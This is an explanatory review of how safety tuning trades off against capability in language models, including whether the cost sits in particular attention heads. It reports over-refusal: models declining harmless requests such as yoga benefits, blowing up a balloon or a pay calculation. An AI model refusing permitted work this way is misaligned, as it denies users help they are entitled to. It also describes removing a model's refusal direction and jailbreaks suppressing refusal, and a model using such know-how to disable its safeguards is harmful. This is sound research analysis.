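# The trade-off between safety and capability in aligned language models, and whether it sits in particular attention heads

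## What safety tuning changes in a language model, and what an attention head is

Safety tuning is further training that makes a large language model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, usually together with training to follow instructions. Safety tuning can also make the model worse at mathematics, knowledge questions and other tasks unrelated to safety. Performance on these tasks is the model's utility. Researchers call the utility lost through alignment training the alignment tax, or the safety tax when safety tuning is the cause.

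Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* that most of this loss comes from changing a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores each head for conflict between safety and utility, then trains only a chosen group. If they are right, developers could avoid much of the loss by not training certain heads, but choosing heads will not help much if safety and capability share the same weights throughout the model.

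### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many of the experiments, keeps 4,096 numbers per token. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024.

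The list of activations is a running sum. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers communicate only through it. If $x$ stands for a token's activations on entering a layer, then the layer (leaving out some rescaling) makes two additions:

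$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{32}\text{head}_h, \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each token separately. The heads are the only part of the layer that carries information from one token to another. Each head has query, key, value and output weights, and it updates token $i$ in four steps:

1. It multiplies the activations of token $i$ by its query weights $W_Q$, and those of token $i$ and every earlier token $j$ by its key weights $W_K$.
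2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and converts them into shares $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. These shares are the attention pattern.
3. It multiplies each token's activations by its value weights $W_V$ and averages the results according to the shares.
4. It multiplies that average by its output weights $W_O$ and adds the product to the running sum of token $i$.

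$$\text{head}(i) = W_O\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

Each query and key vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 dimensions. When the model processes "How do I blow up a balloon?", an attention head at the question mark might give most of its attention to "balloon" and copy information about balloons to the question mark's position.

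A head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. The main CAST experiments train only query weights, so they directly change where a head attends but not what it copies. This restriction has a practical reason. Each head in Llama-3.1-8B has its own query and output weights but shares its key and value weights with three other heads, so training the shared weights for one head also changes the other three.

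Heads within a layer run in parallel and add their outputs together, as Elhage and colleagues point out. That makes a head a natural unit to switch off or train alone, but its effects spread beyond it because every later layer takes the sum as input. Heads also hold far fewer weights than the MLP, which has about four-fifths of those in each layer, based on the dimensions Meta gives. The query weights of all 1,024 heads make up roughly 7 percent of the whole model.

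### How training changes the weights

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. Each training step moves all the trainable weights slightly against the gradient.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to raise the probability of a written response to a prompt, token by token. For a harmful prompt, that response is a refusal, so Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, write the aim of safety training as minimising $-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$. Unless developers add other data, this loss does not penalise the model for getting worse at mathematics or losing general knowledge.

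Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without reinforcement learning, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. It chose DPO over the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO because it found that DPO needed less compute and gave better results, especially on following instructions.

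Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of this tuning while training far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W' = W + BA$. The query matrix of one Llama-3.1-8B layer has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. At rank 32, the setting in CAST, $A$ and $B$ together have about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that such methods typically train less than 1 percent of a model's parameters and still bring large gains on the target task. Despite its name, "full" tuning in the CAST experiments means low-rank updates to all the attention heads, and the MLPs stay frozen throughout.

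### Ablation, patching and the refusal direction

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what depends on it, but methods vary. Zhou and colleagues sometimes shrank a head's query weights almost to zero, so the head still wrote to the running sum but spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. At other times they shrank its value weights, which nearly eliminated its output. Evening out the attention weakened refusals more than nearly eliminating the output did in both chat models they tested, so a head's apparent importance depends partly on the ablation method.

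Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. A researcher might record a head's output on a harmful prompt, then insert it while the model runs on a similar harmless one. If the model then refuses, the inserted output was enough to cause the refusal. Ablation instead tests whether the model can still refuse without the head.

Some interventions act on the running sum itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

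$$r = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

They kept the most effective of the candidates from different layers and positions as the refusal direction, $r$. They removed it by subtracting each activation's component along $r$, giving $x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot x)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Across 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

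However, refusal can be very simple in the space of activations while the weights that produce it are spread across the model. To delete the refusal direction permanently, Arditi and colleagues had to edit every matrix that writes to the running sum, including the output weights of all the heads and MLPs.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing for lack of ability. It finds that the categories have distinct directions, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal also have separate directions. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety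 training), the harmfulness signal remains in the activations while the refusal disappears.

### Three different trade-offs

The term "safety-utility trade-off" can refer to lost capability after safety tuning, to over-refusal, or to lost safety after capability training. The CAST claim is mainly about lost capability, which Cai and colleagues measure with knowledge and mathematics benchmarks.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples whose responses opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. The resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it complied only 39 percent of the time. When Kim and Kim deleted the stock refusals from the training examples and kept the reasons,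 compliance rose to 71 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test set and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.

The average over six capability benchmarks fell only from 54.1 to 53.3. A large change in over-refusal can leave average capability almost unchanged, which is good evidence that over-refusal and capability loss are separate. The score on the knowledge test MMLU dropped by nearly six points, but the same change in Mistral-7B raised it by four, so it is hard to conclude much from either result. In practice, over-refusal and capability loss can still each distort the measurement of the other. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a fully tuned model declined to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes of work, which a mathematics benchmark marks as a wrong answer.

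Over-refusal usually grows with the amount of safety training. In *DataRx* (2026), which covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mixing more safety data into mathematics training generally reduced harmful answers but increased refusals of harmless prompts. In some cases, the extra safety data made the models less safe. Meta tracked both error rates for Llama 3 and found them harder to balance in smaller models. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach similar safety.

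Training a model for capability can also make it less safe. For example, a model that already refuses harmful requests may refuse fewer of them after training on mathematics. This effect is less consistent than its reputation suggests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models on several harmless datasets and found that harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data, then declined. By the end, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average than before. Some of the apparent harm was spurious, because models trained on multiple-choice questions had begun to answer safety prompts with single letters, and the automatic judge marked many of these as unsafe. The weights whose changes reduce refusals during capability training are not necessarily the ones whose changes impair mathematics during safety training.

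### Four meanings of "localised"

Researchers who say that safety, or its conflict with utility, is localised in some component may have any of four tests in mind.

- Removal: the behaviour fails when they ablate the component.
- Reading: they can tell from the component's activations whether the behaviour will occur, or whether the request is harmful.
- Gradients: at that component's weights, the safety gradient and the utility gradient oppose each other, so a small step that lowers the safety loss raises the utility loss.
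- Training: updating the component during safety tuning causes the loss of utility, and freezing it prevents the loss.

The safety tax is the capability a model loses through safety training, so only the training test measures it directly. The other tests are easier to run, but their results can differ. Suppose that one head copies digits from a word problem to the place where the model writes its answer, and that a second head in the next layer does the same job. If we ablate the first head, the model still solves 80 percent of its problems because the second head fills in. By the removal test, mathematics does not depend on the first head. But suppose we instead safety-tune only the first head, and it begins to attend to alarming words rather than digits. It adds what it finds there to the running sum, where the second head's output cannot cancel it. The model then solves only 60 percent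 of its problems, a loss that did not occur when the head was removed.

Real models show related mismatches. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how training to follow instructions changes a model, using tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. Alongside activation patching, Sun and colleagues copied the weights of single components from the trained model into the base model to see which ones carried the new behaviour. Ablating a few middle-layer heads badly damaged performance on the capitals task, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Neurons in early MLPs passed both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly route a signal that the MLP neurons create. They did not study refusal, but their result is a good reason not to infer from an ablation where training has stored a behaviour.

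Opposing gradients are not sufficient either. Cai and colleagues observe that a head with opposing gradients can still be redundant, so CAST combines the gradients with an ablation measure.

It is still unclear how the capability loss from safety tuning is distributed. It might come from a small group of heads, in which case training any of the others should reduce capability very little. Every group of heads might contribute some loss, with the high-conflict ones contributing the most. Or the loss might come from the whole update, so that a given gain in refusals reduces capability by about the same amount whichever weights are trained. In CAST's experiments, the small group is the quarter of heads with the highest conflict scores, which is 256 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing groups is only fair at similar levels of safety, because training that increases refusals less would probably also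 reduce utility less.

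## How much capability safety tuning costs

Published estimates of the safety tax range from almost nothing to two-thirds of a model's reasoning accuracy. Much of that spread comes from differences in the training data, how researchers update the weights and how they score the answers. Researchers have to separate out these effects before they can tell how much of the loss comes from particular attention heads.

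### Early measurements

The concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance predates safety tuning in its current form. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and tested a very mild intervention, a prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. On Python coding problems, the prompt made small models worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

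The following year, OpenAI reported an alignment tax from training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), the common-sense test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the probability of the original pretraining text greatly reduced these losses, and people liked the model's answers just as much. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. Learning to refuse is therefore unlikely to have caused its losses.

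Bai and colleagues included harmlessness training and found that its effect on capability depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests, a drop the researchers called a "severe" alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions with them. The researchers warned that conclusions from small models might not hold for larger ones.

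This result doesn't isolate the effect of learning to refuse. The training started from a raw pretrained model, which follows instructions poorly, and made it both more helpful and more harmless. If a model gained five points from understanding questions better and lost three from learning to refuse, its score would still rise by two. A cleaner test would start from a model that already follows instructions well.

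### Refusal training on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They simplified the making of a safe reasoning model to two stages, in which developers first train an ordinary instruction-following model on worked reasoning and then safety-tune the result. For the first stage, they downloaded three already trained models with 32 billion parameters each, s1.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and LIMO, which all descend from the same Qwen model. For the second, they fine-tuned all the weights of each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

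They compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the chain of thought is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and discusses the particular request before declining it.

The reasoning benchmarks were AIME24 (30 competition math problems), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 math problems). To measure harmfulness, Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and counted the answers that an automatic judge marked as harmful. All figures in the table are percentages.

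| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety tuning | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved reasoning accuracy. After five passes over short refusals, the model scored lower on every benchmark than the Qwen model it came from, so it lost more accuracy than its reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to three questions in ten. The two accuracy losses were therefore measured at different levels of safety. The AIME24 figures are also very coarse,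 since the ten-point loss after SafeChain amounts to three problems.

The other two models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost one point and its harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 percent, while LIMO lost eight points and its harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Since LIMO became no safer, refusing can't have caused its loss in capability.

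Short refusals do much more damage, probably because they train the model to skip its reasoning. All 1,000 examples have the same sentence in place of a chain of thought, so each training step makes that sentence more probable straight after a question. No example shows long reasoning about a harmless question. If the model starts to skip its reasoning in mathematics even part of the time, it will fail problems that it could have solved. Training on SafeChain at least maintains long reasoning.

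Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They noted that a DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain responses, and conjectured from the DeepSeek result that safety data may reduce capability less when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that conjecture on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the table. They started with three existing datasets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 (whose responses contain reasoning based on a written safety policy) and R1-ACT (whose responses follow a fixed structure of understanding the problem, assessing the harm and deciding what to do).

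Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 57.8 percent to 40.7 after training on STAR-1, 21.1 after R1-ACT and 18.5 after DirectRefusal. R1-ACT contains reasoning but lowered accuracy nearly as much as DirectRefusal, which has only a one-line thought, so brevity cannot fully explain the loss. Both datasets use a fixed template, which may matter more. Training on each of the three datasets raised average safety on three test sets above 98 percent, but on a fourth set the R1-ACT model still gave harmful answers 40 percent of the time.

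Xie and colleagues then asked the model to restate each chain of thought and each refusal in its own words, and trained on the restated versions. If a restatement was too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original. With DirectRefusal, accuracy after training rose from 18.5 to 48.7 percent, while average safety fell from 99.5 to 96.3. Because the requests and the decisions to refuse were unchanged, about three-quarters of the capability loss from DirectRefusal came from the wording of the responses. Accuracy rose from 21.1 to 42.3 percent with R1-ACT, but only from 40.7 to 44.1 percent with STAR-1.

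It is less clear which feature of the wording matters. Restating a thousand copies of one sentence probably makes them both more varied and more like the model's usual output, and either change could help. Xie and colleagues also found that a model's mathematics answers drifted further from its original answers as its accuracy fell. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a model that gets worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause.

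*ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the idea further by having the model generate its own safety data, and gives a formal reason for doing so. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $S$ be the set of responses that pass a safety filter. Among all the ways of answering that stay within $S$, the one closest to the original model is the model's own behaviour with the unsafe responses removed:

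$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(S \mid x)} \quad \text{for } y \in S$$

"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The smallest possible divergence is $-\log p(S \mid x)$. If the model already answers a harmful prompt safely one time in four, this is only about 1.4, however long the responses are. Text from another model can be much less probable under $p$ than the model's own safe responses. The argument covers only behaviour on the safety prompts, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its mathematical ability.

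The loss of capability also depends on the amount of safety data. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, ten DirectRefusal examples raised average safety from 38 to 89 percent. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 percent with 100 examples to 16.4 percent with 600, so much of this loss seems to come from training that continues after the model has learned to refuse. Most of the over-refusal, however, appeared with the first ten examples, which raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from zero to nearly half. A thousand examples raised it little further.

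### Smaller updates to the weights

Researchers can also keep the original DirectRefusal data and change how training updates the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that fine-tuning all the weights changes them in many directions. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the change had an effective rank of 40 to 100. But refusal can depend on very few directions, so they trained rank-one updates to the MLPs only.

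This method made three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14B model's coding score, while the 7B model improved. The tests did not include jailbreaks.

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simple linear model that first learns a base task and then a safety task. Full fine-tuning fits the safety task perfectly and forgets the base task. For a low-rank update with enough rank to learn the safety task, they proved that

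$$\text{loss on base task} \;\le\; C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{safety}}}{d_{\text{base}}} + \text{small terms}$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the update, $r_{\text{safety}}$ is the rank that the safety task needs, $d_{\text{base}}$ is roughly the number of directions over which the base capability is spread, and $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Low-rank updates should therefore work best when safety is simple and the capability is complex. To check this, they safety-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had no reasoning training and tested it on three language-understanding tasks. Low-rank updates no longer gave a good trade-off. This fits the theory, but the model was much smaller than the others, and they did not measure how many directions its abilities occupy.

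Low-rank updates don't always preserve capability in larger models either. The "full" tuning in the CAST experiments was also low-rank, and it reduced utility. Xie and colleagues tried low-rank updates on s1.1-7B with both versions of DirectRefusal. The original version did not change the safety scores on three test sets, so the training probably had little effect. The restated version raised average safety to 98.7 percent without a safety tax, since reasoning accuracy was 57.8 percent before tuning and 59.2 percent after.

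An update confined to the MLPs doesn't change any high-conflict heads, so its success is compatible with the CAST claim about where the conflict is located. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman also extended the rank-one update to the attention weights of the 14B model, and the trade-off was similar. If training the heads caused most of the capability loss, including them in the update should have made the trade-off clearly worse.

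### Rewarding correct answers during safety tuning

Developers can also reward the model for correct reasoning while they teach it to refuse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do this through reinforcement learning. They first define the tax. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the average score that a model with weights $\theta$ earns on harmless reasoning prompts. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before safety tuning, the safety tax is

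$$\mathcal{T}_r(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

The measured alignment tax depends on which prompts are averaged and how they are scored. A gain on one skill can offset a loss on another, and an overall improvement counts as zero tax.

SAVeR² trains on a mixture of harmful, harmless and reasoning prompts. The model is rewarded for a correct final answer in mathematics and for a program that gives the correct output in code. For harmful prompts, the reward is the sum of four grades from GPT-4o, which cover whether the chain of thought assesses the safety of the request, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the thought and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers constructive advice. For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model is rewarded when it concludes that the request is fine and answers it well.

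The method also selects its training prompts by difficulty. The model answers each candidate prompt several times, and difficulty is one minus the average reward. Sun and colleagues discard prompts the model already handles, because these produce almost no gradient, and draw most of the rest from around a target difficulty that depends on the model's size. This selection mainly keeps training stable, since training did not converge when they chose prompts at random. To protect reasoning more directly, SAVeR² favours reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient, and removes any part of the safety gradient that still opposes reasoning.

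Sun and colleagues raised the average safety of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters from 44 to 93 percent, while its average over five capability benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.8. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the capability average rose slightly. They describe the tax as effectively eliminated, which is a little too strong. By their own definition, the tax on the 7B model was 0.7 points overall and six points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the reasoning data lowered that coding score by a further 3.6 points, and leaving out the gradient correction lowered it by 1.2.

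Simpler methods also reduced capability far less here than the *Safety Tax* results would suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the 7B model's scores by less than four points on average. Fine-tuning it on STAR-1 lowered its MATH500 score by 2.4 points, whereas fine-tuning s1.1-7B on the same dataset led to a 27-point drop in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The two models learned to reason from different data, and the training settings may also have differed. A figure for the capability lost to a safety dataset therefore means little without the model and training recipe.

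SAVeR² did clearly increase over-refusal. The original 7B model refused 5 percent of harmless prompts, averaged over three test sets. After SAVeR² it refused 22 percent, or 48 percent when the harmless prompts were left out of training.

### Uneven losses across tasks

An average over benchmarks can hide a collapse on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows how much the decline can vary between tasks, although the study used preference training rather than safety tuning. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO on questions about company filings, using low-rank updates in eight of the model's 32 layers. An extra loss term kept the preferred responses probable. Most of the preference pairs favoured long, analytical answers over shortened ones with the figures removed, and the rest favoured calling the right software tool over a wrong one.

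Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each and repeated the training with eight random seeds. Before running six of those seeds, Yuan set two conditions for concluding that training had preserved performance on a task. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the change in accuracy had to lie within five points of zero, and the change had to be within five points in at least seven of the eight seeds. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen because the experiment was too small.

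| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a structured data format | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Routing a question to one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

Extraction passed the test. JSON narrowly failed it, because one confidence interval reached just beyond five points. Routing got much worse in every seed's run, with final accuracy ranging from 49 to 77 percent. The model was supposed to answer with one of five fixed labels, such as "COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE", but many of its errors were labels it had made up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invented labels peaked at 20 percent of answers midway through training and then fell to 11 percent, while valid but wrong labels kept increasing.

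One possible explanation is that, of the three formats, a bare label is least like the long answers that the training favoured. Yuan points out that three tasks are too few to establish this. Extraction also had an advantage, because at least half of its questions concerned a company and filing section that appeared in the preference data. The study covers only one small model and does not cover refusals, and Yuan makes no claim about which part of the training caused the damage. The study still shows that updating 0.034 percent of a model's weights can badly damage one skill while leaving another intact.

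### Multiple choice and written solutions

The format of a test affects how large the capability loss from safety tuning looks. A multiple-choice question can be answered with one letter, but a written solution needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose that safety tuning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5 to 98 percent. The success rate on a one-step question falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but on a 50-step solution it falls from 78 to 36 percent if the model never corrects itself.

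Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores, which can make a loss of capability look smaller than it is. After tuning on DirectRefusal, the s1.1-7B model of Xie and colleagues fell from 81.4 to 10.2 percent on MATH500 but only from 39.9 to 25.8 percent on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The model therefore fell from about 15 points above chance to less than one, losing nearly all the capability that GPQA could measure.

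Refusals and unfinished answers affect the formats differently too. Some evaluations only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, so a model that would refuse the question can still score full marks. When the model has to write its answer, a refusal counts as an error. Xie and colleagues used written answers, and after R1-ACT their model scored 4.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Guessing would score higher, so many of the responses probably contained no usable answer, and the score doesn't measure how much knowledge the model has lost.

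Even two tests of the same model can disagree. Like Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, using the same number of passes and learning rate. Both groups then measured about 35 percent on GPQA, but on MATH500 Huang and colleagues measured 48.8 percent and Xie and colleagues 74.4 percent. Differences in how the groups marked written answers could explain the gap, or chance variation between training runs could. In Yuan's study, extraction accuracy appeared to have fallen to 62 percent midway through training because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99 percent.

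Tests that use single questions may miss losses that appear in longer conversations. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, varied the strength of preference alignment in four models and scored their answers on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. As they strengthened the alignment of Qwen2.5-7B, its score out of ten rose from 8.2 to 8.5 on first questions but fell from 7.5 to 5.6 on follow-ups. The other three models showed no such split, so the effect may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

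An unchanged score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a model can still work through mathematics problems in writing, so evaluating the claim about attention heads requires both knowledge tests and written mathematics tests. Ideally, refusals and malformed answers are counted separately from wrong ones.

### Whether frontier models pay the tax

The reasoning models described so far had at most 32 billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less capability. On the three benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used for both sizes, DirectRefusal lowered the average score from 67 to 21 percent at 7 billion parameters and from 82 to 56 percent at 32 billion. The larger model's 26-point loss is still severe, but the difference between the sizes agrees with the trend that Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

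Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and the score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73. MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That loss is small compared with the large gain in safe reasoning, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and could easily miss damage to long solutions.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method based on the safety of the model's output instead of on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The reward falls in proportion to how harmful a response is and rises with how much it helps the user, including by suggesting a safe alternative. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful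 uses. They were also substantially more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe.

There is no visible trade-off between safety and helpfulness in the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, but that comparison is much weaker evidence about the safety tax. Helpfulness on sensitive requests has more to do with over-refusal than with abilities such as mathematics, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. A new model can beat its predecessor on every benchmark and still be worse at mathematics than it would have been without safety tuning. To measure that loss, researchers would need the same frontier model before and after safety tuning, and outsiders normally get only the tuned version.

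## Why the two aims interfere, and corrections applied to the whole model

Safety and general capability depend on many of the same weights, so a training step that makes refusals more likely can also change how a model does mathematics. A short calculation estimates the size of this side effect and divides it among the attention heads. It also helps explain why several remedies work without singling out any heads.

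### The effect of one training step

Let $L_s$ be the safety loss and $L_u$ the utility loss, with gradients $g_s$ and $g_u$ at the current weights $\theta$. For a small change $d$ in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L_u(\theta + d) \approx L_u(\theta) + g_u\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the utility loss. A safety step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $d = -\eta g_s$, so the utility loss changes by

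$$\Delta L_u \approx -\eta\, g_u\cdot g_s + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_s^{\top} H g_s$$

The gradient term, in $\eta$, raises the utility loss when the dot product is negative, which is called gradient conflict. The curvature term, in $\eta^2$, can raise the utility loss even without gradient conflict, because the utility gradient changes as the weights move.

Suppose that training changes only query weights. Each query weight in Llama-3.1-8B belongs to exactly one head, and a dot product is a sum over weights, so we can group the sum by head:

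$$g_u\cdot g_s = \sum_h g_u^{(h)}\cdot g_s^{(h)}$$

This is exact. Every head has a definite share of the gradient term, and the shares add up to the whole. The curvature term does not divide so neatly:

$$g_s^{\top} H g_s = \sum_h g_s^{(h)\top} H_{hh}\, g_s^{(h)} + \sum_{h\ne k} g_s^{(h)\top} H_{hk}\, g_s^{(k)}$$

The block $H_{hk}$ describes how changing head $k$ alters the utility gradient at head $h$. Each pair of heads has such a cross term. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads but 523,776 pairs, so together the cross terms could matter even if each is tiny.

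In the earlier example, two heads copy the same digits, and either can do the job alone. Safety-tuning either head alone raises the utility loss by 1 unit, but tuning both raises it by 3.5 units because neither can then make up for the other. Freezing either head while tuning the other therefore avoids 2.5 units of loss. A ranking that scores each head separately would miss most of this increase.

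The conflict is therefore local only if a few heads account for most of the gradient term and the cross terms among the remaining heads are small.

The balance between the two terms also shifts during training. If the weights kept moving in one direction, the gradient term would grow in proportion to the distance and the curvature term in proportion to its square. Suppose the first step has a gradient term of 0.001 and a curvature term of 0.00001, so almost all the damage seems to come from gradient conflict. After 100 such steps both terms would equal 0.1, and after 1,000 the curvature term would be ten times the gradient term. Real training does not follow a straight line, but the CAST runs take about 1,250 steps, so measurements at the starting weights could miss much of the eventual damage.

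### Why the angle between gradients can mislead

Researchers often describe conflict by the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between the two gradients. The dot product also depends on their lengths, or norms:

$$g_u\cdot g_s = \|g_u\|\,\|g_s\|\cos\phi$$

Suppose that head A has a cosine of −0.6 and both of its gradients have norm 0.1. It contributes −0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.006 to the dot product. Head B has a cosine of −0.1, but both of its gradients have norm 1, so it contributes −0.1. Head A has six times as much conflict as measured by the cosine, but the change to head B raises the utility loss about 17 times as much. CAST uses the cosine for the gradient part of its score and a separate ablation measure for the head's importance.

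Cosines between gradients also tend to be close to zero. The dot product of two random vectors sums many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so in $n$ dimensions the cosine typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 524,288 query weights of one head in Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 0.0014. Real gradients vary along far fewer directions, so chance cosines are larger, but a cosine of −0.1 can still reflect a real conflict.

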